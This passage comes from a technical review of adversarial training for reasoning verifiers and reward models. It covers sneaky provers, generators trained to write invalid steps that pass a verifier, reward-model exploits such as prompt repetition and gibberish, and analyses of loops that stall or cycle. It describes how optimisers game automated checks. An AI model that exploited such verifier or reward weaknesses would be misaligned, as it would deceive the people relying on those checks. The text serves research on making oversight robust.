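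Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, tried using a second model. They train a solver only for correctness, then freeze it. A translator rewrites the solver's work into an easily checked form and must keep the solver's answer, right or wrong. A sneaky version of the translator receives the correct answer and must argue convincingly for a different one. They train a verifier on the output of both translators.

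The solver and translators were versions of Llama-2-7b-chat, a model from Meta with seven billion parameters, and the verifier was a Qwen model with 1.5 billion. There were 8,000 problems for the translators and 8,000 for the verifier. Kim and Lee also built their own version of the ordinary game for comparison. They tested all of the models on 1,024 problems:

| Model | Share of correct answers |
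|---|---|
| Starting model | 9.6% |
| Solver trained only for correctness | 57.0% |
| Solver followed by the translator | 56.9% |
| Their version of the ordinary game | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so the loss of accuracy almost disappeared. The accuracy gap with the ordinary game probably overstates the benefit. Kim and Lee point out that their ordinary prover could not reason before writing its proof, which may also have lowered its accuracy.

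It is less clear whether the translations are easier to check, since they were not tested with people. In the paper's example, 42 books are borrowed on one day and three times as many on the next, and the problem asks for the total. By round 8 the translator's solution is much shorter. It works out 42 and 126, then gives the answer, 168, without adding the two numbers. The label depends only on the answer, so the game doesn't require the missing step. A step verifier should reject a conclusion reached this way, or at least flag the missing addition.

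### Did the verifier's gains appear again?

Kim and Lee's limited results agree with OpenAI's. The sneaky translator needed more training steps to become convincing in round 2 than in round 1. In their version of the ordinary game, the sneaky prover could not match the helpful prover's scores in round 4, even after eight passes through its training problems, and they stopped there.

Neither result shows how sound the verifier had become. Kim and Lee did not train separate attackers, so the shared weights could explain the delays, as they could in OpenAI's main experiment. They also trained the attackers through a very small set of added weights, which may have limited what the attackers could learn. Finally, they doubled the share of training data given to each new round. By round 8, the first batch of solutions would supply well under 1% of the verifier's training data, so an old exploit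 could more easily return.

*Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) applied the same from-scratch retraining to code. GPT-4o-mini, the verifier, had to decide whether a Python program met its specification, with help from a larger model, GPT-4o, as the prover. Half of the programs contained a subtle bug, typically a change of about seven characters, that made them fail at least one test. In each of eight rounds, the researchers trained both models on all the exchanges so far.

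The two best designs let the verifier question one or two provers that always argued for accepting the program, whether or not it worked. Accuracy rose by about 11% compared with a verifier trained alone. Most designs also had fewer programs that the verifier misjudged in all ten attempts. This is good evidence that a weak verifier can learn to use an untrustworthy prover, but the comparison does not separate the effects of repeated rounds and conversation.

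The experiment also had a problem with false rejections. The training data kept only exchanges in which the verifier had guessed correctly, so a verifier that began by rejecting most programs collected mostly examples of correct rejections and became even more reluctant to accept. The researchers fixed this by replacing the verifier's guess with the true label in some exchanges. Kirchner and colleagues used equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions, which guards against the same problem.

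### Attacks without an answer key

Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, ran a similar loop on general reward models. These models score a chatbot's responses by how much people would like them, so most of their inputs have no correct answer to look up. The researchers, mostly at the chip company Nvidia, used a second reward model in place of a key. They trained an attacker to write responses that the target scored highly and the second model scored very low:

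reward = target's score − λ × second model's score

This applies only if the target's score is above its average for ordinary responses to the same prompt. Otherwise the attacker receives a penalty. With λ above 1, a lower score from the second model increases the attacker's reward more than a higher score from the target does.

Against three leading reward models, human judges agreed that the attack had succeeded in 100%, 83% and 79% of the sampled cases. Attacks that only maximised the target's score succeeded in 18% to 24%. One model gave high scores to responses that repeated the prompt, another did not penalise gibberish in the middle of a long answer, and the third gave high scores to text without punctuation. Attacks on one model transferred weakly or not at all to the others.

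In each round the researchers added about 1,000 of these responses to the training data, each paired with an ordinary response marked as better, and trained a new reward model from scratch. After two rounds their attack no longer worked. To test the repaired model against a different kind of attacker, they trained an ordinary chatbot on its scores. The chatbot kept improving for two to three times as many steps as one trained on a standard reward model. This matches Kirchner and colleagues' finding that verifiers hardened against deliberate attackers also resist a prover that simply maximises the score.

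Performance was best with about 1,000 attack examples and fell with more, probably because the examples were too alike. Rounds after the second brought little further gain, and the whole procedure took three times as much compute as ordinary training. The attack cannot find responses that fool both reward models, so the fact that attacks stopped succeeding after round two doesn't show whether any such responses remain.

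None of these experiments tested a retrained verifier against a prover stronger than the ones that had attacked it. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a survey of verifier errors, cites a verifier without an answer key that rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weaker model but only 17% from a stronger one. That verifier had not been retrained on repeated attacks, so the drop might be smaller for one that had. But Kirchner and colleagues define soundness only against provers from the same family as the one being checked, so their definition does not cover a stronger model from outside that family.

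## What changes when the attacks are single reasoning steps?

Kirchner and colleagues attacked their verifier with whole solutions, so the label on a wrong solution did not show which step was wrong. An attacker can instead change one step of a correct solution. The developers then know where any error is, and the verifier can learn from a label on that step. But a single step has no final answer to check against a key, so the developers need another way to decide whether the change made the step invalid.

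Early verifiers for entailment trees also learned from altered steps, but the program that altered them never adapted to what the verifier accepted.

### Invalid steps made by rule

Yang and colleagues could take valid steps from their entailment trees, but the dataset had no invalid ones, so they wrote a program to make some. It deleted premises from a valid step, or used a keyword search to replace a premise with another fact from the same problem. It also made steps whose conclusion copied a premise. For RuleTaker, a second dataset of simple sentences built from templates, it negated the conclusion.

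These labels are easy to produce, but some are debatable. In one step of the cheese argument, the premises are that cold objects do not melt in the cold and that the cheese stays cold, and the conclusion is that the cheese will not melt. Without the first premise, the step becomes "the cheese stays cold, so the cheese will not melt", which most people would accept but the program labels invalid. Yang and colleagues also acknowledge that copying a premise is technically valid but useless, so their verifier learned to judge usefulness as well as validity.

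Yang and colleagues read 100 steps from each of three systems. They judged 43% valid for an earlier model that wrote the whole proof at once, 65% for their own prover without the verifier-guided search, and 77% with it. The verifier probably removed many invalid steps, but nearly a quarter of the remaining steps were invalid. A retraining loop would have added these to the training data, but they did not retrain the verifier.

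The verifier helped much more on RuleTaker than on the entailment trees. Without its scores, the share of right answers on RuleTaker fell from 99.3% to 67.0%. On the entailment trees, the share of fully correct proofs fell only from 33.3% to 31.9%, about as much as the results varied between training runs. Part of the reason is that RuleTaker includes statements that cannot be proved, and a system has to learn to give these low scores. The program's errors were also probably closer to the real ones on templated sentences than on sentences that people wrote. None of the program's rules applies a conditional backwards, as in the metal spoon example, or turns "most" into "all".

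Mechanical changes to text may be even less useful against newer models. Bukharin and colleagues tried two older attack methods on reward models, one that swaps words for synonyms and one that alters the style. Both usually failed. The researchers think this is partly because the methods were designed for weaker models such as BERT.

### A generator that learns which errors pass

Juneja and colleagues replaced the fixed program with a trained attacker, which they call the generator. The generator and the verifier both start as copies of Llama-3.1-8B, a language model from Meta with eight billion parameters. The generator rewrites a step from a correct solution, the verifier accepts or rejects the result, and an automatic check decides whether the rewritten step is really invalid. The two models then receive these rewards:

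| Rewritten step, according to the check | Verifier accepts it | Verifier rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid | Generator +1, verifier −1 | Generator 0, verifier +1 |
| Valid | Generator −1, verifier +1 | Generator −1, verifier −1 |

The generator isn't penalized when the verifier catches an error, so it can try unusual ones. The penalty for valid steps stops it from copying the original. In a similar game by Chen and colleagues between a "sneaky generator" and a critic, the loser of each contest gets a negative reward, so the generator is penalized when its error is detected.

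Juneja and colleagues train one model for five updates while the other stays frozen, then swap. Training lasts 5,000 steps, so the models take turns hundreds of times, compared with a handful of rounds in Kirchner and colleagues' experiments. The verifier also keeps its weights between turns instead of starting again. Half of its training data are correct steps from MATH, a public set of competition problems. The other half are errors from the current generator and from earlier versions of it, which are included so that the verifier doesn't forget old errors.

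Two additions keep the game stable. The generator and the verifier each receive a bonus for varied output and a penalty for moving far from their starting point, which discourages the generator from relying on a single kind of attack. The training algorithm adjusts each update using the previous one, which reduces the tendency of two competing models to keep adapting to each other without settling. The paper proves that this method converges under strong assumptions about the game.

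One problem shows how the errors developed. A die's faces are numbered 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 8. If the first roll is odd, all the odd numbers on the die double, and if it is even, all the even numbers halve. The task is to find the probability that the second roll is a 2.

- After 500 training steps, the generator miscounted, claiming that the die had three odd and three even numbers.
- After 1,000 steps, it wrote that an odd roll doubles every number on the die. This looks fine to anyone who doesn't reread the problem.
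- After 3,000 steps, it correctly worked out that the chance of a 2 is 2/6 after an odd roll and 1/6 after an even one. It then took the plain average, 1/4. But an even first roll is twice as likely as an odd one, so the answer is (1/3 × 2/6) + (2/3 × 1/6) = 2/9.

As with Kirchner and colleagues' correctness-gated reward, any invalid step earns the generator more than any valid one, even if the verifier easily detects it. The verifier could again learn to recognise the attacker's style, because its valid examples come from reference solutions and its invalid ones from a language model. The automatic check reduces this risk by requiring the rewritten step to stay close to the original.

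### How the automatic check works

The check first compares the rewritten step with the original. The new step must be between half and twice as long, must have a similar meaning according to a small language model, and must not be identical. There is also a limit on how much of the text can change. The check then tests whether:

- the algebra or the numbers differ from the original
- the step contains an illegal operation, such as dividing by zero
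- the conditions of a theorem fail
- the units are inconsistent
- the names, numbers and variables still match up.

As printed, the paper's formula labels a step invalid only if every test gives a positive result. Miscounting the odd faces of a die involves no theorem, units or illegal algebra, so the formula would label a step with that error valid. Requiring just one positive result would not work either, because one of the tests is positive whenever the two steps share a moderate number of names and numbers, as harmless rewordings also do. The program presumably combines the tests in some other way.

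Whatever the exact rule, comparing a step with a reference can mislabel a valid step when more than one step would be correct. Suppose the original step is "Two of the six faces are odd, so the chance of an odd number is 1/3," and the generator writes "Four of the faces are even, so the chance of an even number is 2/3." Both steps are valid, but the check may label the new one invalid because the numbers differ.

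The generator would then be rewarded for the check's mistakes. If the verifier accepts 95% of valid steps and 5% of invalid ones, an invalid step earns the generator 0.05 on average, while a valid step that the check mislabels earns 0.95. This gap grows as the verifier improves. Meanwhile, the verifier loses reward for accepting mislabelled valid steps and learns to reject them. Having people label a few hundred of the generator's successful steps late in training would show how often this happens.

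### Did the verifier help solvers?

Juneja and colleagues tested their verifier by having it guide four other models, called solvers, on mathematics problems. A solver could make up to five attempts at each step. The solvers had between 12 billion and 120 billion parameters, all larger than the generator that had attacked the verifier, but they were trying to solve the problems, not to fool the verifier.

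The main comparison was with ReST-MCTS, a method that trains a process reward model on a fixed collection of steps from a tree search. Juneja and colleagues report an average gain of 3.4 percentage points over it across five benchmarks. That figure does not match their results table. Many of the averages printed there are not the averages of the scores beside them:

| Solver | ReST-MCTS, printed average | ReST-MCTS, recalculated | Adversarial training, printed average | Adversarial training, recalculated | Gain, recalculated |
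|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 81.7 | 80.7 | 83.0 | 83.3 | 2.6 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 82.3 | 80.3 | 85.0 | 83.2 | 2.9 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 72.6 | 79.9 | 85.2 | 81.8 | 1.9 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 56.9 | 51.0 | 58.6 | 52.9 | 1.8 |

The recalculated gain averages 2.3 points, and the printed averages would give 4.6, so neither produces 3.4. Weighting the benchmarks unequally cannot explain the Gemma-3-27B row, because the printed averages differ by 12.6 points while the two verifiers are never more than 6.4 points apart on any benchmark.

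Juneja and colleagues rely on that row to argue that verifiers trained on fixed data can become harmful as solvers get larger. In the paper's averages, ReST-MCTS with Gemma-3-12B is 1.6 points better than Tree of Thoughts, which needs no trained verifier, but with Gemma-3-27B it is 7.6 points worse. In the recalculated averages, it is 1.3 points better with the 12B solver and 2.2 points better with the 27B solver.

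The gains also vary by benchmark. Averaged over the four solvers, the adversarially trained verifier beat ReST-MCTS by 5.2 points on OlympiadBench and 3.1 points on JEEBench, but was 0.9 points worse on MATH500, the benchmark closest to its training data. The paper reports its largest gain, 5.3 points, for JEEBench, although that number fits OlympiadBench better. The AIME and AMC column labels may also be swapped, since every solver scores far higher on AIME, the harder competition.

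The project's website repeats the 3.4 and 5.3 figures. The paper's summary for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, says only that the gains were largest on problem types outside the training data. That claim does agree with the recalculated results.

A solver can also judge its own work, without a trained verifier. By recalculated averages, self-judging did better than ReST-MCTS when the solver was Gemma-3-27B or GPT-OSS-120B. It trailed the adversarially trained verifier by 1.1 points with Gemma and 2.3 points with GPT-OSS-120B. So large solvers may get much of the benefit without a trained verifier.

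On SciBench, a set of university science problems, the average gain over ReST-MCTS was 1.5 points. The gains with Gemma-3-12B are strangely uniform. In all ten subjects, the adversarially trained verifier scored 3% to 4% higher than ReST-MCTS in relative terms, including a rise from 10.0 to 10.4 in quantum chemistry. Averaging over many runs could produce a score such as 10.4, but a real improvement would probably vary more between small sets of problems. Tree of Thoughts beat both verifiers with this solver, with 47.6% overall against 43.2% for the adversarially trained one.

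### What happens without the stabilising methods

The researchers also trained versions of the verifier without the bonus for varied output or without the modified update rule. The averages below, recalculated from the individual scores, cover three mathematics benchmarks with GPT-OSS-20B as the solver.

| How the verifier was trained | Solver's average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full method | 84.7% |
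| Without the bonus for varied output | 80.4% |
| Without the modified update rule | 78.7% |
| Without either | 77.9% |
| ReST-MCTS, on fixed data | 81.3% |

Leaving out either method made the adversarially trained verifier worse than the one trained on fixed data. So a developer who quickly alternates between attacking and retraining a verifier, but gets the training settings wrong, could do better with an ordinary dataset.

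The quality of the attacker seems to matter too. Replacing the generator and verifier with 13-billion-parameter models improved accuracy by about 3.8 points in total, and the larger generator helped more than the larger verifier. Juneja and colleagues suggest that a larger generator exposes the verifier to a wider range of errors. The larger model was Llama 2, a generation older than the smaller one, so size may not be the only difference that mattered.

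### Errors that the verifier caught and missed

The verifier also had the highest accuracy, precision and recall of the verifiers tested on a subset of the human-labelled test steps in PRM800K. This is the paper's most direct evidence of how well the verifier judges steps, because solver accuracy depends on many other things. But the steps came from ordinary solutions and were not written to fool this verifier.

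In one of Juneja and colleagues' examples, a solver was asked for the value of (x⁵ − 1)/(x − 1) at x = 1. It cancelled x − 1 from the top and bottom and got 5. The cancellation is invalid at x = 1 because it divides by zero. The adversarially trained verifier rejected the step, but ReST-MCTS accepted it.

Another of their successes is doubtful. In a chemistry problem, a solver calculated the pressure of a liquid column from its height, and the researchers credit the verifier with noticing that the solver had not converted centimetres to metres. But the solution gives 26.9 pascals for a height of 0.28 cm, which is correct only if the solver did convert the units. The formula above the results was loosely written, and the verifier may have objected to that. If so, this was a false rejection or close to one.

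The verifier repeatedly missed errors in which a solver applied a theorem without checking its conditions. In one, the solver used Jensen's inequality to show that

a/(1 + a²) + b/(1 + b²) + c/(1 + c²) ≤ 3/2

for positive numbers that add up to 3. Jensen's inequality works here only if the function x/(1 + x²) is concave over the whole range of possible values, and above √3 it is not. The conclusion is true for a simpler reason, which is that x/(1 + x²) is never more than ½. But the step that the verifier accepted is invalid.

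In the other example, the solver applied a test for series whose terms alternate in sign to this one:

Σ (−1)^⌊√n⌋ / √n

The signs come in runs, with three minuses, then five pluses, then seven minuses, so the test doesn't apply. The series diverges because the terms in each run add up to about 2 in absolute value, however far along the series the run is. The paper's comment on the example wrongly describes the series as convergent, though not absolutely, which suggests that people also find it hard to check a theorem's conditions.

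Juneja and colleagues suspect that their generator was too small to write such errors convincingly. Another possible explanation is that the automatic check often misses these errors, because determining whether a theorem's conditions hold can be a mathematical problem in its own right. The check would then label the invalid step valid, the generator would get −1 for writing it, and training would steer the generator away from the errors that the verifier most needed to be trained on. In that case, a larger generator alone would not solve the problem.

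### Solver accuracy and false acceptance

A verifier can improve a solver's accuracy and still have serious exploits. Suppose it always accepts one kind of invalid step, which an ordinary solver writes once in 10,000 steps. If solutions have ten steps, about one solution in 1,000 contains the error. Fixing the verifier would raise accuracy by at most about 0.1 percentage points, too little to notice in these experiments. But a prover trained on the verifier's score could learn to put that kind of step in every solution.

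Accuracy can also rise because the verifier rejects fewer good steps. The solver then wastes fewer of its five attempts, even if the verifier accepts as many bad steps as before.

In one experiment, Juneja and colleagues trained Gemma-3-12B by reinforcement learning on MATH, with a reward for correct final answers plus the verifier's scores for the steps. Its accuracy on MATH500 reached 86.8%, compared with 83.0% when the scores came from ReST-MCTS and 80.0% with the reward for final answers alone. On JEEBench the three results were 58.6%, 51.6% and 48.2%. These gains are larger than those from using the verifier as a guide, and the prover evidently did not collapse.

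This is mild pressure compared with a deliberate attack. The reward for correct answers discouraged the prover from exploiting the verifier at the expense of accuracy, and the researchers trained only a small set of added weights. The reward also summed the verifier's probabilities over all steps, so each extra step the verifier accepted raised it. Rahman and colleagues' provers learned to pad their solutions even when the reward used the share of correct steps, and a sum encourages padding more strongly. A longer training run without the reward for correct answers would be a harder test.

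None of these results comes from testing against a new attacker, such as a generator trained against the finished verifier. Kirchner and colleagues did train new attackers against their verifiers, so their evidence of robustness is stronger, though their verifiers scored only whole solutions.

### Disagreement between verifiers as a label

Bukharin and colleagues labelled whole responses using the disagreement between two reward models. This needs no reference solution, so it can work on almost any text. They note that the kind of game Kirchner and colleagues used only works on tasks where a rule can check the answer. Juneja and colleagues' check has a similar limit because it needs a correct step to compare with.

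Juneja and colleagues adapted the method to single steps. They trained two process reward models on PRM800K with different random seeds, used them to find adversarial steps, and trained a final verifier on the results. With Gemma-3-27B as the solver, the final verifier averaged 59.9%, compared with 60.0% for a verifier trained on the same human labels without any attack and 81.8% for the game with the automatic check.

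Disagreement may still be useful for finding invalid steps. Two models that differ only in their random seeds learned from the same examples, so they probably accept many of the same errors. Bukharin and colleagues designed their method for chatbot responses, and another team's adaptation may not have been tuned as carefully. Pairing a process reward model with a differently trained judge would be a fairer test.

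### Arguments outside mathematics

I found no experiment that runs the retraining loop with an entailment-tree prover, or with attacks on single steps of legal, scientific or everyday arguments, though a more thorough search might find one. The SciBench results show some transfer from mathematics to science, but those problems also have numerical answers. The closest experiments are the human attacks on entailment classifiers, which produced premises and conclusions in ordinary language, but not steps in a longer argument.

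Part of Juneja and colleagues' method would carry over directly. Entailment trees supply correct steps for a generator to rewrite, and the limits on length and wording don't depend on mathematics. Each step lists its premises, so a judge can assess it without reading the rest of the argument. But the tests of algebra, numbers and units would be of little use, so people or other models would have to label the rewritten steps. The generator would produce thousands of these, so people could check only a sample.

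A developer could start without a generator by collecting the invalid steps that an ordinary prover gets past the verifier. Yang and colleagues read 100 steps from their finished proofs and found 23 invalid. At that rate, 2,000 accepted steps would contain about 460 invalid ones. A judge who errs 2% of the time would flag about 451 of these along with about 31 valid steps, so about 6% of the flags would be wrong. A current prover would make fewer mistakes, so finding the same number would take more reading, and a larger share of the flags would be wrong.

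## When does the process stall or go round in circles?

Repeated retraining can fail even when every label is correct. It stalls if each new verifier fixes most of the errors in its training data but keeps a few that every earlier version also made. It goes round in circles if fixing one exploit reopens an older one. Trained models usually fail to learn a few of the corrections in their data, and that can be enough to stop progress.

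### Why progress can stop after three rounds

Shirali, Abebe and Hardt (2022), in *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks*, analyse a simplified version of the loop. Applied to a step verifier, it runs as follows:

1. Developers train a verifier on the current mixture of examples. It misjudges at most a small share of that mixture, written ε (epsilon).
2. Attackers find everything that the verifier misjudges, and the developers take a representative sample of it.
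3. The next mixture combines the original data with the errors from every round so far, in equal parts.

The model's assumptions are optimistic, since real attackers find only some of the errors and real labels contain mistakes. The negative results should therefore apply even more strongly in practice.

If ε were zero, the loop would work quickly. Each verifier would correctly judge every step that earlier versions had misjudged, so no two versions would share an error. A majority vote of three versions would then always be correct.

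With ε above zero, the versions can share some errors. Half of the second verifier's training mixture consists of the first one's errors. The verifier misjudges at most ε of the whole mixture, so it repeats at most 2ε of those errors. For the third verifier, the errors of each earlier version make up a third of the mixture, so it repeats at most 3ε of them. If the original data is typical of the steps that the verifier will face, the chances that two versions are wrong about the same step are at most:

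- first and second: ε × 2ε = 2ε²
- first and third: ε × 3ε = 3ε²
- second and third: 2ε × 3ε = 6ε²

A majority vote fails only when two versions are wrong together, so its error rate is at most 11ε². This bound is 0.11% if ε is 1% and 2.75% if ε is 5%. If ε is above about 9%, the guarantee is no better than that of a single round of training.

The guarantee applies to the vote. For the newest verifier alone, it weakens each round on ordinary data, from ε to 2ε to 3ε, because the original data makes up a shrinking share of the mixture. The theorem therefore doesn't help a developer who deploys only the latest version.

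More rounds may not help. Shirali and colleagues prove that for any number of rounds, and any weighting of the batches and votes, there are cases in which the vote's error rate is at least ε²/8. Their construction relies on errors the versions share. Suppose ε is 5% and every verifier misjudges 2.5% of steps. One in 40 of those errors comes from the same exploit, such as inferring "all" from "most", and the rest vary in kind from round to round.

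The developers add the errors to the training data and retrain. The next verifier learns to reject the other 39 in 40 but still accepts the exploit. It is therefore wrong about 2.5% of that batch and of every earlier one, which is within its allowance of 5%. It also makes new errors elsewhere, so the next batch looks much like the last. This can continue for 40 rounds, and voting does not help because every version accepts the exploit.

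In this example the exploit appears in only 0.06% of ordinary steps, but a prover that trains against the verifier could use it in every argument.

Rounds after the third could still remove most of the remaining errors, because the limits 11ε² and ε²/8 differ by a factor of 88. Both limits also shrink with ε, so a larger verifier that fits its data twice as well has limits a quarter as high. In the model, developers assign weights to whole batches. The theorem does not cover developers who sort the errors by kind, notice that the step from "most" to "all" keeps coming back, and give it much more weight.

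Unreliable labels make the outlook worse. Suppose that 5% of steps are so ambiguous that their labels are effectively random, and that the verifier misjudges another 1%. It will disagree with the label on about half of the ambiguous steps, so about 71% of the errors that the attackers find (2.5 of every 3.5) will be ambiguous steps from which it can learn nothing. Shirali and colleagues prove that when the ambiguous share exceeds ε, ambiguous steps make up a substantial part of the training mixture for a number of rounds that grows with the ratio of that share to ε. Step verifiers face a real risk of this because annotators often disagree about which step of an argument is the first faulty one.

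### Nesting the rounds

Shirali and colleagues also propose a more elaborate design. The developers run three rounds and combine the three verifiers by majority vote. The attackers then look for errors in the vote, and the developers use those errors to start another set of three rounds. After three sets, the developers take a majority vote of the three votes.

This design's error rate is at most of order ε³, compared with ε² for the simple loop. If ε is 5%, ε² is 0.25% and ε³ is about 0.01%, though both guarantees also include constant factors. The researchers had hoped a second layer would square the error again, to ε⁴, but proved that it cannot guarantee an error rate below ε³/2.

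To achieve the gain, the attackers have to work through nine rounds, and a third layer would take 27. The longest loop that Shirali and colleagues knew of had 20 rounds, which Wallace and colleagues ran on ten paragraphs. The rounds must also happen in sequence, because separate teams working in parallel might find the same errors. The final system has to run nine verifiers on every step.

They considered adding a correction to the existing model after each attack, as in the machine-learning method boosting, instead of retraining from scratch. In theory, the error then falls to zero. But one version becomes very slow when there are many possible inputs, and the other needs a calculation over all possible inputs, which is impossible for written arguments.

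### How often does the loop stall?

The theorem shows that a bad sequence of verifiers exists, but not that one is likely. To see how often the problem arises, Shirali and colleagues simulated the loop on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and on 50,000 entailment examples from SNLI. They trained a small model on each dataset and kept only the examples it got right, so that a perfect classifier was certain to exist. Then they trained new models of the same design, giving more weight after each round to the examples that earlier models had missed. They ran the whole process 100 times on CIFAR-10 and 50 times on SNLI.

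The majority vote did not reach zero error on either dataset, however long the loop ran. On CIFAR-10, the vote's error rate in round 4 was only weakly correlated with its error rate in round 25 (0.18, which could be chance). A better predictor was whether the vote also made the errors that early models shared. This measure's correlation with the final error rate was 0.46 on CIFAR-10 and, measured at round 6, 0.68 on SNLI. This suggests that the shared errors in the worst case also occur in practice, and developers can look for them by comparing the mistakes of successive verifiers.

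The models were tiny, with 40,000 and 120,000 parameters, and nobody wrote new examples to fool them. A modern step verifier would probably fit its data far better, but the prover would also be searching for invalid steps that the verifier still accepts.

### Two exploits that take turns

A loop can also go round in circles. This can happen when the prover knows how to run a rule backwards and how to drop a condition from a rule, but the verifier can learn to reject only one of these exploits at a time.

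The process goes round in circles if the developers retrain the verifier only on the latest batch of errors. Once the verifier rejects one kind of invalid step, A, the prover switches to another, B. The developers then retrain on B, the verifier starts accepting A again, and the prover goes back to A. After every round, the developers can report that the previous exploit no longer works, even though the prover still fools the verifier every time.

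If the verifier forgot A only because A was missing from its training data, keeping all the earlier batches solves the problem, because after training on both exploits it rejects both. But if the verifier is too small to learn both, or relies on a crude rule that fits only one, it will probably reject only the exploit that is more common in its data. The table assumes that the loop starts with one batch of A, that each round adds one batch, and that the verifier does not change when the two exploits are equally common in its data.

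| Round | Batches of A | Batches of B | The verifier rejects | The prover uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | A | B |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | A | B |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | B | A |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | B | A |
| 5 | 3 | 2 | A | B |
| 6 | 3 | 3 | A | B |

The verifier now switches every two rounds instead of every round, but the prover still always succeeds.

This resembles fictitious play, a procedure for solving games that George Brown proposed in 1951. Each player repeatedly chooses the best reply to the average of its opponent's past moves. In the same year, Julia Robinson proved that in two-player games with finitely many moves and directly opposed interests, the players' average behaviour approaches an equilibrium, a pair of strategies that neither player could improve on alone.

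Her proof does not cover the retraining loop because, although the verifier trains on the whole record as in fictitious play, the prover responds only to the latest verifier. The proof also covers only long-run averages. Over the long run, the verifier in the table rejects each exploit half the time, which matches the equilibrium strategy, but it is fooled every time because the prover always uses the exploit it currently accepts. A verifier that chose at random which exploit to reject for each step would be fooled half the time.

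Developers could get closer to the average by keeping old versions and picking one at random for each step. But a prover that can retry a rejected step would get past this defence after two attempts on average. Requiring both versions to accept a step is safer because it blocks both exploits, but it causes more false rejections. If each version wrongly rejects 5% of valid steps, the pair could reject up to 10%.

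Kirchner et al. and Juneja et al. kept errors from earlier attackers, which removes the simplest cause of cycling but not the one in the table.

### What the equilibrium theorems prove

Researchers who train provers and verifiers against each other often appeal to a theorem that the game has a good equilibrium. The idea comes from Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*. In their game, the prover always argues that the answer to a yes-or-no question is "yes", and the verifier tries to answer correctly. They found that whether an equilibrium must be sound (no prover can trick the verifier into a wrong "yes") and complete (some prover can convince it whenever "yes" is correct) depends on who commits to a strategy first.

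| Order of play | Is every equilibrium sound and complete? | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier first, before anyone sees the question | Yes | Nothing |
| Both at once, before anyone sees the question | No | The verifier ignores the prover, and neither gains by changing alone |
| Prover first, then verifier, before anyone sees the question | No | The prover's best move is to send messages that carry no information |
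| Any order in which the verifier sees the question before choosing its strategy | No | The verifier picks a strategy that always gives the right answer to that one question |

When the verifier moves first, it chooses the strategy that gives it the best result after the prover's best reply. If a sound and complete strategy is available, any other gives a worse result, so the verifier chooses that one.

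The theorem assumes that such a verifier is available. If every verifier that the developers could train has some exploit, even the best one can be fooled. The retraining loop also differs from the game in the theorem. The verifier still goes first in each round and the prover responds to it, but the developers train each verifier on what earlier provers wrote, without working out how the next prover will respond. Anil and colleagues found that calculation too difficult in general. In their experiments they looked for equilibria of simultaneous play, which need not be sound.

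Kirchner and colleagues prove a similar result for a prover with a helpful and a sneaky role. When the verifier moves first, the two are in equilibrium exactly when the verifier is perfect and the prover is perfectly helpful. The proof makes weaker assumptions about the rewards than Anil and colleagues do, but it assumes the prover can produce any solution to any problem. That assumption makes the equilibrium sound, because the verifier must reject every wrong solution that could be written. A language model can produce only some of these, so a verifier could be in equilibrium with it and still accept a wrong solution that a different model would find.

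Neither theorem shows that training reaches the equilibrium. Kirchner and colleagues say they have no formal guarantee of finding one efficiently with neural networks, and aim for an approximate one. Anil and colleagues prove that ordinary training succeeds in a toy problem. The prover sees a single bit, 0 or 1, and always wants the verifier to say 1. It can send the message "1" only if the bit is 1. Training leads the prover to send "1" whenever it can, and the verifier to say 1 only on receiving that message. But the message "1" in this game is a proof that the prover can't fake, and ordinary prose has no equivalent.

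They also tested a small visual task in which the verifier had to decide whether a 10 by 10 grid of squares contained a blue plus sign or a red one. It could look at only part of the image, and the prover told it where to look. After training, the researchers froze the verifier and optimised the prover's messages directly against it. The verifier's "yes" answers were still correct 99% of the time, while those of a verifier trained only with a cooperative prover were always wrong under the same attack. So training can find a good equilibrium in a small game where seeing the right squares is enough to determine the answer.

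### Does alternating training converge?

Juneja and colleagues claim that their alternating training of a generator and a verifier converges to an equilibrium at a steady rate. They argue that the penalty for moving away from the starting behaviour and the bonus for varied output make each player's objective concave in its own strategy, so it has a single peak when the other player's strategy is fixed. From this they conclude that the game as a whole is "strongly monotone", the condition under which their algorithm provably converges.

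That conclusion does not follow, because concavity concerns each player separately, whereas monotonicity also depends on how they affect each other. A small version of their game shows the difference. Let x be the probability that the generator writes an invalid step, and y the probability that the verifier accepts whatever it writes. With their rewards, the averages are:

generator's reward = xy − (1 − x)

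verifier's reward = (1 − 2y)(2x − 1)

Call the rate at which a player's reward rises with its own number its slope. The generator's slope is 1 + y and the verifier's is 2 − 4x. A game is monotone if, for any two pairs of values of x and y,

(change in generator's slope × change in x) + (change in verifier's slope × change in y) ≤ 0

In this game the left side is −3 × (change in x) × (change in y). It is positive whenever one of x and y rises and the other falls, so the game is not monotone.

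The penalty and the bonus lower the left side, but not enough to make the game monotone. Juneja and colleagues give each a weight of 0.01. Together, the two terms add a curvature of 0.08 to each player's objective when x and y are near one half, where the effect is weakest. Monotonicity requires them to add 1.5, nearly 19 times as much.

This doesn't show that the training fails to converge. In the small game, multiplying the generator's whole objective by four would cancel the interaction between the players and restore the condition. But the published proof doesn't include this adjustment, and it is unclear whether a similar one would work for two language models. Also, training changes a model's weights, and an objective that is concave in the model's probabilities need not be concave in its weights. Juneja and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote, saying they do not claim to find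 the equilibrium.

Even a proof that training converges would not show that the verifier is sound. Suppose the generator has found a kind of invalid step that the verifier cannot distinguish from a correct one. Half of the verifier's training data is correct steps and half is the generator's, so the verifier is right half the time whether it accepts or rejects them, and its average reward is zero either way. The verifier then has no incentive to change, and neither does the generator, whose reward increases with how often the verifier accepts.

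The penalty and the bonus then decide the outcome. If they have equal weights, the verifier settles between its original behaviour and a coin toss. A verifier that began by accepting 90% of these invalid steps would end by accepting 75%, and the game would be in equilibrium at that point.

### Nine rounds of attack and repair in Go

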